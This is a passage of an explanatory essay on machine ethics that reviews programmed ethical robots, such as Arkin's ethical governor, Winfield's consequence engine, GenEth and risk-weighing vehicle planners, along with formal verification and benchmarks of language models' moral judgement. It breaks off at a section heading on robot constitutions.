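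If Hew and Sparrow are right about where a machine's rules come from, full automation in the strict sense, where no person sets the moral judgement, is rarer than it looks. Somebody has nearly always set that judgement, perhaps without realising. For example, an engineer who never thought about late medicines may fix a robot's speed at the factory. That engineer has still chosen a value for *w*, and the hospital accepts it by switching the robot on.

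## What have robots with programmed ethical rules achieved?

A few roboticists and philosophers have deliberately built moral judgement into machines by writing software that applies moral rules or scores to each new situation. Their machines have steered other robots away from a hole, withheld fire in simulated battles and distributed risk among simulated road users. Critics reply that machines can be made safe without built-in moral judgement.

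### Safe machines or moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that people prevent harm from machines through safe design and limits on use, and that robots need no moral reasoning for it. Their examples include lift doors with sensors that stop them closing on people, lawnmowers with guards over their blades, and chainsaws, which people keep out of nurseries. They don't object to robots in hospitals, but they argue that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role there. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and looks for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing, while the operator still decides what to do. If a robot is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where it works. The program AlphaGo's moves are unpredictable, but this is harmless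 because it can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, but not for some other machines. A robot that is merely safe would avoid pushing you into a river but wouldn't rescue you from one. An automated vehicle may have to weigh one person's safety against another's. A care robot built only for safety might insist that a patient take medicine he has refused. Formosa and Ryan want machines to make moral judgements in such cases when asking a person would be too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They also point out that restrictions have a moral downside. If automated vehicles had to stay in zones without pedestrians or human drivers, people everywhere else would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

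These cases show that somebody has to make a moral choice, but not that the machine has to reason about it. A hospital that chooses *w* has weighed visitors against patients before its robot starts work. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas makes a similar point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight machine ethicists and commentators each reply separately to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Rosas thinks that current healthcare robots need only rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Programmers derive these rules from ethical principles, but the principles need not appear in the program. He expects this to change once machines can learn about any subject and move around freely.

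His co-author Fabio Fossa argues that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, anyone who automates the task hands over the moral part too. Designers could make the machine stop whenever a moral question came up, but then it would not be autonomous and few people would want it. The argument seems right for city traffic, which is too varied for anyone to list the cases beforehand, but wrong for a robot that travels between a pharmacy and six wards. So designers face some moral choices that they cannot settle case by case, though fewer than Formosa and Ryan's examples suggest.

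Safe design can still come first in a robot with programmed ethical rules. Adam Poulsen gives the example of an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take control because he values independence, but takes it back if he is about to hit someone. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, was less keen than Poulsen on using such machines. He agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, but thought a moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed in 2019.

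The software engineer John McDermid would rather designers stopped thinking about moral machines. In *The complex problem of building a 'moral machine'* (2019), he argues that a car could make moral decisions only if it had general artificial intelligence, and that it is unrealistic to expect a car to make a judgement that no human driver would have time to make in a crash. Formosa and Ryan draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of time, because a driver acts on instinct when deliberation is too slow, whereas a computer may be able to compare several options before the impact. A program also needs very little intelligence to rank outcomes on a scale that people have given it, whether or not that counts as a moral decision. McDermid's practical advice is more persuasive. He thinks the biggest ethical challenge for designers is to determine when they have enough evidence of safe behaviour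 to put a car on the road, and rules about crashes don't help them do that.

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They deny that machines can deliberate about morality, because a computer does not understand what its symbols mean. But they ask readers to imagine a coffee machine that dispenses drinks without anyone pressing a button, and that serves young men but never old women. Its makers would have to correct it, even though the machine has no opinion about either group. An automated vehicle also acts without waiting for commands, so its makers should constrain what it does to people.

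In their design, every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger when the vehicle would injure that person more severely. A "valence" adjusts the claim for features that the public thinks relevant, such as vulnerability or age. A "profile" is a rule for settling conflicts between claims. Under the "risk-averse altruist" profile, the vehicle protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its own passenger at severe risk. People choose the claims, valences and profiles, and should keep revising them. Despite the paper's title, the design therefore contains many ethical judgements, all made by people. McDermid would still object to part of the design, since he does not want surveys of public preferences to determine the value of a life.

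Formosa and Ryan could call this vehicle an artificial moral agent, and Evans and colleagues would deny that it is one, even if they all agreed on how its software works. The name matters somewhat, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that people will think a "moral" robot cares about them. But it doesn't affect how often the vehicle hits a cyclist, which depends on what the software calculates.

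### A veto on forbidden actions

The simplest of the well-known designs, the "ethical governor", can only block actions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed it for armed robots in the late 2000s. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it works in four steps.

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, for instance that the target is a tank or that a hospital is nearby.
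2. It compares these statements with constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if doing so breaks no prohibition and some obligation in its orders requires it.
3. It estimates the collateral damage for each available weapon and aiming point, and looks for a combination that keeps the damage proportionate to the military value of the target.
4. If it finds none, it withholds permission to fire.

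Arkin added an "ethical adaptor", which can make the constraints stricter, but never looser, based on the results of an attack. Arkin describes this as a functional equivalent of guilt, although no feeling is involved. If an attack does more damage than the software predicted, the robot may lose the use of some of its weapons.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) class Arkin's work as simulation rather than experiments on real robots. One of his scenarios drew on an incident in Afghanistan in which fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because of their location. This shows that the governor applied its constraints. The simulation supplied the location and identified the people as fighters, so it did not test whether a robot could recognise a cemetery through smoke or tell a fighter from a mourner.

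Arkin's choice of warfare as a domain made his task easier in two ways. As Formosa and Ryan note, there is already broad agreement on the rules of war, so he did not have to invent his constraints. Holding fire also usually does no harm in itself, so the governor can default to doing nothing in uncertain cases. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h has no such default. Braking, swerving and carrying on all expose somebody to risk, so it needs some way to compare bad options.

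### Simulating what happens next

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that could sometimes compromise its own safety to keep a second robot from harm. Its "consequence engine" is an onboard simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving about. The software generates possible next actions, simulates each one, and scores the outcome for the safety of the robot and of any human.

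The engineering magazine Create Digital described the robot's rule for choosing between actions. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human, even at some risk to itself.

Winfield's team tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck ran the engine and others stood in for people. In the first trial, the robot only had to avoid a hole, and it did. In the second, a stand-in headed for the hole, and the robot diverted it by moving into its path. In the third, two stand-ins headed for the hole at the same time. The robot sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 runs both fell in, according to a New Scientist report that Gizmodo quoted.

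The robot's consequence engine runs continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second. Winfield (2025) uses this to explain behaviour that journalists described as the robot fretting over its decision. In an invented example, the simulator predicts a harm of 0.50 if the robot goes left and 0.51 if it goes right, so the robot goes left. Half a second later the humans have moved a little and the figures have swapped, so the robot turns back. Each decision is the best one according to the rule, but together they leave the robot in the middle while both humans fall into the hole. Winfield says that in one run the robot could easily have reached the second human but failed to do so.

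A robot that chose at random at the start and kept to its choice would probably have done better. An engineer could get most of the benefit by making the robot keep its current choice unless another is better by some margin. The fault was in how the rule worked over time, and nobody would have found it by reading the rule. This is a good reason to run trials with physical robots. The team later used larger humanoid robots called NAOs, and *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) includes a video of a run in which an "indecisive" robot manages to save both.

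In a blog post at the time of the experiments, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. His 2015 Robohub article, *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper. She thought the robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, but could not choose the right action all things considered. Winfield places it in Moor's third category, explicit ethical agents, because it models and compares the results of its actions. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow hard-coded rules and cannot justify what it did.

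The harm in these trials was also easy to score, since a robot either fell into the hole or didn't. A consequence engine in a hospital would have to compare injuries with late deliveries of medicine, and its simulator could not supply the weight *w* needed for that comparison.

### Working out a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to get such comparisons from experts. Their early program MedEthEx advised on dilemmas in medical ethics, and a later one, EthEl, dealt with patients who refuse their medicine. In 2010 they put a principle of this kind on a robot. Vanderelst and Winfield knew of no other real robot with moral principles except Winfield's own. *GenEth* (2014) generalised the method so that an ethicist could produce a principle for any domain.

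The ethicist describes each case by how far two possible actions satisfy or violate certain duties, and says which action is better. In an invented case, a robot can either notify a doctor that a patient has refused a drug or accept the refusal. The ethicist scores each action from −2 to 2 on preventing harm and on respecting autonomy, and the scores for accepting are subtracted from those for notifying. If the drug is a mild painkiller, notifying scores 1 on preventing harm and accepting scores −1, a difference of +2. On respecting autonomy the scores are −1 and 1, a difference of −2, and the ethicist says the robot should accept the refusal. If the drug is insulin, the difference on preventing harm rises to +4, the difference on respecting autonomy remains −2, and the ethicist says the robot should notify the doctor.

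GenEth then looks for a rule that fits these verdicts, using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules people can read. It starts with a rule that approves everything and tightens it until it excludes the choices the ethicist rejected but still includes those she approved. Here it might produce "notify the doctor if the difference on harm is at least 3 and the difference on autonomy is at least −2". More cases would add further conditions or alternative sets of conditions.

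A threshold of 4 would fit the two verdicts equally well. If a third patient refuses a drug for which the difference is exactly 3, the answer depends on how the learning method generalises, and no ethicist has considered that case. But anyone who reads the rule can see that another case is needed at that point. The same gap would be much harder to see in a neural network trained on the same verdicts.

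The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. One of the five had worked on the project, so the test was not entirely independent. How good 88% is also depends on how far the ethicists agreed with one another, because no system could have matched more than 80% of the answers to a question that divided them four to one. People had also described each dilemma before the test began. A robot on a ward would have to work out for itself that a refusal scores −2 on harm, and Graff thinks this part of the task requires moral sensitivity.

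In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons recommend keeping people involved where there is no agreement on the ethics, and they want to blame a machine's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. They also reject the idea that ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

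### Distributing risk on the road

Automated vehicles have to make trade-offs several times a second, and the outcomes are rarely certain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) therefore presents a planner that decides how much risk each person should bear, rather than whom to hit. The planner repeats four steps as the vehicle drives.

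1. It generates many possible paths, and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level available.
4. The vehicle follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

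The risk to a road user is the probability *p* of a collision multiplied by the harm *H* it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where everyone will go, and the planner calculates *p* from the uncertainty in that prediction. It estimates *H* with a formula that was fitted to American crash records and accounts for how suddenly the collision would change a person's speed. That change depends on mass. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a 13.5-tonne truck, the car undergoes nine-tenths of the total change in speed and the truck one-tenth. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate formula because nothing protects them. The planner ignores age and gender, unlike the design by Evans and colleagues, in which a valence may reflect them.

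Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But their scale is based on the probability of an injury at or above a fixed severity, so it treats the two alike if both meet that threshold. Treating them alike is also a judgement, one that a relative of someone who died might well dispute.

In ordinary driving, the total cost of a path includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no valid path is left, the cost includes only risk. The risk cost has four terms, in which *R* is the risk to one road user and *n* is the number of road users.

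| Term | How the planner calculates it | Effect on the choice of path |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, *J*_B | the sum of all *R*, divided by *n* | favours low overall risk |
| Equality, *J*_E | the average difference in *R* between pairs of road users | favours similar risks for everyone |
| Maximin, *J*_M | the largest *H*, raised to the power γ (at least 1) | avoids the gravest possible harm, however unlikely |
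| Responsibility, *J*_R | the sum of *r* × *R*, with *r* from 0 to just under 1 | gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves |

The planner combines them as *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R, where each *w* is a weight that people must choose.

An invented example shows how the terms can conflict. An automated vehicle is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, or slow down a little and pass wide, nearer to the oncoming car. In a collision, the cyclist would suffer the most harm, 0.6 on the close pass and 0.5 on the slower one.

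| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the vehicle's passenger | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Bayes term | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |
| Equality term | 0.0073 | 0.0020 |
| Maximin term, γ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maximin term, γ = 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |

Only the Bayes term favours the close pass, because the overall risk is slightly lower. The equality term favours the wide pass, because the close one concentrates the risk on the cyclist. The maximin term also favours the wide pass, but its influence depends on γ. With γ at 1, the difference between the two paths is nearly twenty times as large on the maximin term as on the equality term, so with equal weights the maximin term would outweigh the other two. With γ at 10, the two differences are about the same size. Geisslinger and colleagues introduce γ as a discount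 because the maximin term doesn't account for how unlikely a collision is. Someone who adjusted γ to make the vehicle drive more smoothly would also be deciding how much a remote chance of grave injury should count.

The responsibility term is morally the most contentious. It reduces the weight of risks to people who break traffic rules or bring heavy vehicles onto the road, and to drivers who had room to avoid a collision, such as a driver about to hit the vehicle ahead. It is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian may run into the road because someone is chasing her, and the planner would not have that information. They keep *r* below 1 so that the vehicle always gives some weight to her safety.

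They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner's vehicle ran about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision injures them more.

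The evidence from collisions is weaker. In the accidents simulated by Geisslinger and colleagues, the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The clearest result is therefore that the ethical planner did well on the measure of risk it was designed to reduce. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the vehicle, and they gave the other principles equal weights as an example. They propose no values for general use and want society to agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk.

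Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, have since criticised the planner for estimating every risk from the vehicle's own point of view. If the vehicle overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in ahead, the manoeuvre seems safe to the planner because the vehicle's sensors track the other car throughout. The other driver has not seen the vehicle coming and cannot predict what it will do, so the risk is much higher from her position. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore have the planner estimate the risk of each encounter from both points of view. The estimate for the other driver includes how uncertain that driver is likely to be about the vehicle's movements.

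Three kinds of planner were tested in 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. The egoistic planner minimised the risk to its own vehicle, the altruistic planner minimised the risk to everyone else, and the collective planner minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put its own vehicle at considerable risk without protecting others consistently better than the collective planner did.

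At the T-junctions, the collective planner tended to wait for other traffic before turning, but its vehicle covered only about 1% less distance on average. It could also be more assertive when other drivers could predict its movements well. In one merging scenario, the vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and otherwise slowed down and joined behind them.

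Averaging the two perspectives amounts to adding up everyone's risk, which is Geisslinger and colleagues' Bayes principle with better estimates of the risk each person faces. The collective planner has no term for equality or for the worst-off, so it would accept the close pass in the invented example if the totals stayed the same. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels rather than observing real drivers, because models of how other road users see an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. As in the earlier study, they measured success by the planner's own estimates of risk. The percentages are good evidence that the choice of perspective matters in planning, but they don't predict how many injuries the collective planner would prevent on a road.

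### What a proof can establish

Simulations and trials test a robot only in the situations that somebody runs. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster tried to cover every situation by applying mathematical proof to programs that control machines such as unmanned aircraft. Their agent has beliefs about its situation and a set of plans. Its designers label each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and rank the principles by how serious a violation is. The agent may choose a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan involves a worse violation.

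Researchers check such programs with a model checker, which goes through every state a program can reach and looks for one in which a stated property fails. Suppose a hospital robot can hold three beliefs: that a person is in its way, that it is carrying an emergency drug and that an equipment trolley is beside it. Each may be true or false, so there are eight combinations. The robot can stop, carry on or swerve. Its designers rank injuring someone as worst, then delaying an emergency drug, then damaging equipment. If all three beliefs are true, carrying on would injure the person, stopping would delay the drug and swerving would scrape the trolley, so the robot should swerve. The model checker confirms that the program makes the right choice in this state and the other seven. For a real program it may have to go through a very large number of states, but if it finishes without finding a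 failure, the property holds in every state the model can reach.

The model checker's result is much stronger evidence than 33 runs with e-pucks, but only about whether the program follows its ranking. If the designers had ranked damaged equipment as worse than delayed drugs, the robot would stop and let a patient wait for adrenaline to avoid scratching a trolley, and the model checker would confirm that it always did so. A strict ranking has no *w* either. Any injury counts as worse than any delay, so the robot would let a patient in cardiac arrest wait to spare a visitor a bruised shin. The people who chose the ranking have to judge whether that is acceptable.

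The proof also does not establish that the robot's beliefs are true. If the camera mistakes a visitor for a coat stand, the robot may run into her without violating its ethical policy. And the model checker tests only the properties that someone thinks to specify. It could have found the dithering in Winfield's robot if someone had specified that the robot must always commit to a rescue in time, but nobody had a reason to do so before the trials.

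Verification is still useful to whoever approves a machine, because it narrows the possible causes of bad behaviour in a way that a trial does not. If a verified robot does something objectionable, either its beliefs were false or its ranking was wrong, and investigators need not suspect the code that connects them. The ranking needs the closest scrutiny, since a small change to it can reverse what a robot does. In one later experiment, a robot waved its arms to stop a person from choosing the wrong response button. When its programmers changed one line of code, the robot became competitive, and another change to the same line made it aggressive. A model checker could have verified all three versions, each against its own specification.

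## Can machines learn moral judgement from people?

The weights and rankings in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner and in Dennis's verified agents came from the few people who built them. Other researchers have tried to learn such priorities from many more people by collecting moral verdicts on thousands or even millions of cases. They use the verdicts either to train a program, adjusting it until its answers resemble people's, or to test an existing one by counting how often its answers match the verdicts. Either way, somebody has to write the cases, choose the judges and decide what to do when the judges disagree.

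A good score on a test of moral judgement can mean that a machine predicts popular verdicts, reasons well or is fit to decide. Suppose a patient refuses a drug, and a hospital robot must either accept the refusal or call a nurse. Its software may correctly predict that most people would accept the refusal. It may also reason well, taking into account that the drug is a mild painkiller and that the patient understands what he is refusing. It may still be unfit to decide because its camera misses signs that the patient is confused, its answer would change if the question were reworded, or nobody has agreed to take responsibility for what it does. Most of the evidence so far is about predicting popular verdicts, and much less is about fitness to decide.

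### Forty million verdicts about crashes

The largest collection came from the Moral Machine, a website where Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors which of two groups a car should kill when it could not avoid killing one. The experiment, published in 2018, gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, as Takemoto (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. The scenarios varied nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness and species (human or pet), the number on each side, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to hit them. Visitors most strongly favoured saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

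Researchers measure a factor's influence by calculating how much visitors' choices change on average when that factor changes and the others stay the same. For example, if visitors saved the younger group in 75% of cases and the older group in 25%, the effect of age would be 0.5.

These averages describe the people who visited the website, most of whom came from Western countries. They also hide disagreement. If half the visitors always wanted the car to swerve and the other half always wanted it to stay on course, the average effect would be zero, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Showing that people have a preference also doesn't justify it. Visitors tended to favour people of high social status, which is hardly a reason for a manufacturer to build a car that does the same. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission had already ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, sex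 or other personal features.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, which applied the same idea to everyday life. They trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly compiled from earlier datasets, to give a verdict on any short description. For instance, it judged that killing a bear was wrong but that killing a bear to save your child was acceptable. People who checked its answers accepted up to 92.1% of them. A journal version of the work appeared in 2025.

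Critics objected that the crowd workers who supply such judgements do not represent the people whom the verdicts may affect. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Verdicts*. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so outside extreme cases there may be no correct answer for a model to match, and different ways of combining people's verdicts produce different answers. Delphi also had to answer without asking questions, even when the answer depended on missing details. Whether you may ignore a phone call, for example, depends on who is calling and why. A later system, ClarifyDelphi, was designed to ask for such details.

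### Getting closer to the average visitor

Delphi needed special training, but general-purpose language models now give moral verdicts without it. Takemoto measured how closely 75 configurations of such models matched the Moral Machine's visitors. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the largest had about 1,000 billion. Each configuration judged 10,000 crash scenarios, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Takemoto then calculated the effect of each of the nine factors on the model's choices and compared these effects with the human averages:

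*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Here *m* is the effect of a factor on the model, *h* is its average effect on people, and *D* is the distance between the two sets of preferences. Larger models were closer to people, and *D* was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times the size therefore has a *D* about 21% lower, and halving *D* takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially the small ones. Release date made no clear difference after Takemoto allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to rule out gradual improvement.

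The distance does not show whether a difference from people is a fault. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately designed their planner to ignore age. If the effect of age on people's verdicts were 0.5, a language model that also ignored age but matched people exactly on the other eight factors would have a distance of 0.5. A model that was off by 0.15 on every factor would have a distance of only 0.45, so it would count as better aligned. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure reflects an average preference, not a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet shown that a shorter distance means better judgement in practice. The scaling result is good evidence that larger models predict popular verdicts about crashes more accurately, but a car maker would still have to decide whether those verdicts should influence how its cars behave.

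### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons behind people's and language models' moral verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. In 300 of the cases, the judges also picked their reasons from a fixed list. Seven language models did the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority verdict in 88% or 89% of cases.

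Pairs of human judges also agreed 88% of the time, but this does not mean the models did as well as people, because matching a majority is easier than matching another individual. When three judges split two to one, two of them match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. With 88% agreement between pairs, the average judge must have matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because each judge's own vote helped to form it.

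The reasons matched much less well. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the total number of different reasons the two had picked. If a person chose harm and dishonesty and a model chose harm and disrespect, the overlap would be one third. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. People did not share many reasons with one another either, so those averages alone are weak evidence against the models.

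The stronger evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one case, a driver says he isn't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labelled it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people used "irrelevant" most often (38% of the time), while the three leading models labelled the excuse "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

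A program that reacts to the theft and not to the logic of the excuse gets this case right, but it might reject a good excuse, such as that the toll no longer exists, because the driver also mentions that the car is stolen. A robot that has learned to stop for hospital gowns makes the same kind of mistake. The study drew on only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, which limits the comparison. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict. So a hospital cannot rely on those reasons to predict how the model will behave, and has to test it by varying the details of a case, as with the dummy in an overcoat.

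### Writing a good moral analysis

How often a model agrees with popular verdicts may not show how well it reasons. For the MoReBench benchmark, Chiu and colleagues had professional philosophers list the points a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should contain, usually 10 to 30 per dilemma. Leading models wrote analyses of the dilemmas, and most scored only about 60 to 75% against the lists.

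Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that these scores underrate the models. A good essay about a dilemma need not mention everything relevant to it, so an omission does not show ignorance. They asked models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The models also raised many points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After they had these criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

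This is a reasonable defence of the models, but the results for small models make it less impressive. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' content. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than three points below the best model. A test that barely separates such models from the largest ones probably measures how many considerations a model can list, which is easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis. Language models also did the rewriting and the scoring. Zhu and Lazar mention work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity, so a model that can list the relevant considerations may still be swayed by irrelevant ones.

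*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites several studies in which people preferred a model's moral advice. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. In an earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and rated GPT-4's higher than people's on almost every measure. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of the evaluations, participants could identify those more often than chance, possibly because the computer's seemed better.

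Such ratings are better evidence that the advice is clear and considerate than that it is right. Clear, considerate advice has some value to a person with a dilemma, but the readers did not see what happened to anyone who followed it, and they may have mistaken polished prose for wisdom. A robot, unlike an adviser, may act before anyone has time to read its advice.

### From a verdict to a decision

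Hosseini and colleagues studied how language models make a moral judgement and then a decision based on it. In their scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health, for example by drinking heavily. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those people gave in an earlier study. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated this patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43.

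The models' answers stopped matching people's when the task was to allocate the kidney. About 68% of people gave it to the patient who had not harmed his health. Models that reasoned at length did so only 9% of the time, and the others 25% of the time. Most models chose at random instead. Average agreement that it would be unfair to decide by the patient's past behaviour was 5.6 out of 7 among the models and 3.9 among people. The models also assigned the patient much less responsibility if he could not have known about the health risks, but this made little difference to people's judgements.

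The models did badly when measured against popular opinion. But a lottery between two patients who need the same kidney is a respectable policy, and excusing someone for what he could not have known seems better than ignoring the question. Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the people were right. Measuring agreement more precisely would not settle the matter for a hospital, which would still have to decide whether past drinking should count at all. The hospital would also need to know which model it was buying, because choosing a model means choosing an allocation policy, just as choosing a speed means choosing a value for *w*. Llama-4-Scout gave the kidney to the patient with healthy habits almost every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to the other patient in about a fifth of its answers.

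The people who wrote these scenarios had already picked out the facts that mattered. Snoswell and colleagues found the same in nearly all of the 69 papers they surveyed, which evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%.

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
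| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 (48%) |
| Used anything other than text | 5 (7%) |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 (4%) |
| Gave the model raw information from which to pick out what mattered | 1 (1%) |

These papers mostly do not test an ability close to what Graff calls moral sensitivity. A robot on a ward would need this sensitivity to pick out what matters from video and sound.

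Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether a model is reasonable rather than whether its answers are correct. A reasonable model gives verdicts within the range that sensible people could accept, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This would suit safety engineers, who can prepare for mistakes they can foresee. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, but that may be easier than agreeing on a single answer for every case.

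### What a robot would have to notice

In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) put models in a position more like a robot's, using short video clips that people had filmed from their own point of view during everyday activities. A model saw still frames covering about five seconds and had to propose what the person should do next, give reasons, and connect each reason to something visible. Human annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips, following instructions that philosophers had reviewed. A language model annotated another 1,230 clips.

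Two people independently annotated 20 of the clips to check reliability. Their agreement was 0.81 on the list of possible actions and 0.91 on the reasons, but only 0.61 on which action to choose. Annotators who saw the same reasons could still reasonably prefer different actions, so the researchers gave models credit for matching any listed action.

The main score combines three measures: how well the model recovers the annotators' actions, how well it recovers the facts, and how well it connects the two. Li and colleagues multiply these measures and take the cube root, so a model that does very badly on one cannot make up for it on the others. GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the 12 models tested, at only 0.385. Models were usually better at describing the scene than at finding the full range of sensible actions. In a badminton clip, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the game but proposed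 serving the shuttlecock over the net, when the person filming was holding it out to a nearby player.

A model's score of 0.385 measures how similar its proposed actions are to the annotators' actions, not the share of decisions it gets right. Three people who each proposed an action for 30 of the clips averaged 0.257 on this measure. Models that were asked only to name an action scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set of clips. Li and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison between people and models, and it does not show that the models judged better. It does show that sensible people can score poorly, probably because the annotators did not think of every reasonable action. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models and finding particular faults than for deciding whether any of them is fit to control a robot. It also tests only the actions that a model proposes,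 without a robot carrying them out.

### Constitutions for robots

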